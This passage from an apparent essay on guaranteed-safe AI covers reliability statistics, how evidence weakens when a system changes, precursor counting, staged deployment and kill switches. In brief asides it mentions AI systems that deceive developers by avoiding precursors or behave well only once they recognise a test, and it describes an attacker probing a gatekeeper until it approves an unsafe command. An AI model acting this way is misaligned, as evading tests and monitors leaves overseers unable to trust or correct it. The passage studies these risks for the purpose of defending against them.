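Salako and Muhammad show that one false alarm can reduce an assessor's confidence in a monitor to zero, and that no later run of successes can restore it. This happens when the assessor believes the monitor can't be perfect but has no evidence on how its failures divide between false alarms and missed detections. The most pessimistic assumption is that a good monitor's failures would all be missed detections, so a monitor that gives a false alarm can't be a good one.

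If the log records one failure without its type, the confidence can recover. Salako and Muhammad warn against this because a less informative log then supports a more optimistic conclusion. To avoid both results, developers need to record each type of failure separately and have evidence that neither type is vanishingly rare.

Operating experience can also go into the world model. *Probabilistic Model Checking of Robots Deployed in Extreme Environments* (2018) uses conservative Bayesian inference to estimate the probability of catastrophic failure in a model of a robot from data that contain no such failures. The vessel's developers could do something similar with ordinary statistics. If the fifty vessels make five million moves without a jump, the developers can be 95% confident that the probability of a jump is below 6e-7 per move, or 0.00006 per batch. They can then add jumps at this rate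 to the model and prove a new limit of about 0.00008 per batch.

The new limit is more than four times the original one, and it depends on data that have a 5% chance of being misleading. But it is much closer to an integrity figure, because it includes an event that the first model ruled out by assumption and because further records from the vessels can refute it.

### When something changes

Evidence about a system comes from a particular version running in particular conditions. In Salako and Muhammad's example, each group of data covers one version of the software, one type of road, one kind of weather and a narrow range of speeds. Data from one group may be poor evidence about another.

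| Change to the vessel | What remains valid | What the developers have to redo |
|---|---|---|
| New controller | Measurements of how the vessel responds to a given command | The certificate and the 0.1, which depends on both controller and vessel |
| New catalyst | The proof that the limit holds for any upward probability up to 0.1 | The measurements of upward moves and jumps |
| An attacker gains access | Proofs that cover everything the attacker can do | Any failure rate measured on ordinary commands |

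Proofs have an advantage over tests when a system is updated. Dalrymple and colleagues expect that once a specification and good verification tools exist, verifying a new version will take far fewer resources than repeating a full set of tests. The checker can confirm a new certificate in moments, but the measurements behind the model take as long as before.

ARIA adds that anyone relying on a proof needs good reason to think it is about the system in question. A developer who updates the controller but keeps the old certificate has no proof for the new controller, even though the old proof is still valid.

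Salako and Muhammad cite statistical methods that use a system's operation before a change to support claims about it afterwards, assuming the change was an improvement. That assumption may be reasonable for a small, well-understood repair. It is harder to justify for a retrained neural network, which may improve on common cases while getting worse on rare ones.

A system can also change its own surroundings. Dalrymple and colleagues give the example of human drivers who become more aggressive around driverless cars as they get used to them. A million safe miles from before that change would then be weaker evidence of the cars' present safety. They argue that developers of powerful AI systems should assume such shifts will occur, since the systems themselves will create new situations.

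An attacker is worse because they choose the demands. A gatekeeper that wrongly approves one unsafe command in 1,000 has a 99% chance of approving at least one of 5,000 varied attempts. The attacker can then resend that command, and the gatekeeper will approve it every time. The one-in-1,000 figure was correct for randomly chosen commands, but it no longer predicts how often the attacker will succeed.

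### Harms that cannot become data

The plant's engineers corrected the trip's failure rate after finding three broken trips, and nobody was hurt. Many proponents of guaranteed-safe AI worry most about catastrophes, and nobody can let enough of those happen to estimate a rate. A record with no catastrophes is also weak evidence that the rate is below a very low limit, because confirming that would take far too many hours of operation.

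One reply is to count precursors, less serious events that can lead to the harmful one. In the vessel, a batch's pressure has to pass through every lower value before it reaches the trip point, unless it jumps. The table shows how many batches a year should reach each pressure in the fifty vessels.

| Steps above the set point | Batches a year if the model is right | Batches a year if upward moves have a probability of 0.2 |
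|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5,556 | 12,500 |
| 2 | 617 | 3,125 |
| 3 | 69 | 781 |
| 4 | 8 | 195 |
| 5 (trip point) | 0.85 | 49 |

In a week, about 12 batches should rise two steps above the set point. If the engineers find 60, they know the model is wrong, probably before there has been more than one demand on the trip.

The usefulness of precursors depends on how reliably the sequence of events connects them to the harm. A runaway reaction causes harm without going through that sequence, and an AI system that is trying to deceive its developers might avoid producing any precursors. Dalrymple and colleagues make the related point that testing may not expose a system that can recognise the test environment and behave well there.

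Another reply is to limit each deployment. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest that a system could run for a fixed period, then shut down or move to a safe mode unless the verifier approves it again. Salako and Muhammad describe a similar idea for driverless cars, with developers expanding use in stages that each rely on earlier safe operation. Salako (2025), in *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems*, works out the most pessimistic probability that software will keep running without failure, the figure a developer needs before starting the next stage.

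Dividing a deployment into stages doesn't by itself make it safer. By Littlewood and Strigini's reasoning, a system with 1,000 failure-free hours and no other evidence has a 91% chance of completing the next 100 hours without a failure, but only a 50% chance of completing ten such stages in a row. Staging helps if an early failure does less damage, because the system controls one vessel instead of fifty, or if the developers learn more from each stage than that no failure occurred. It helps much less with a harm that could spread from a single small deployment.

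The remaining reply is to put a device like the vessel's trip between the AI system and the harm. Dalrymple and colleagues mention remote kill switches and DNA synthesisers that provably cannot make certain pathogens. Technicians could test a power cut-off every month and calculate its PFDavg from the faults they find, without modelling the AI system. The bound on the AI system would then be a limit on demands, as it is for the vessel.

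But a trip needs a condition it can detect and a safe state it can still reach. Excess pressure is easy to measure, and venting removes it. No sensor can detect a harmful plan so directly, and cutting the power does not contain a pathogen that has already left the laboratory. A restriction on the synthesiser acts earlier, before the machine fills the order, but it blocks only the sequences it recognises, and only on machines that have it.
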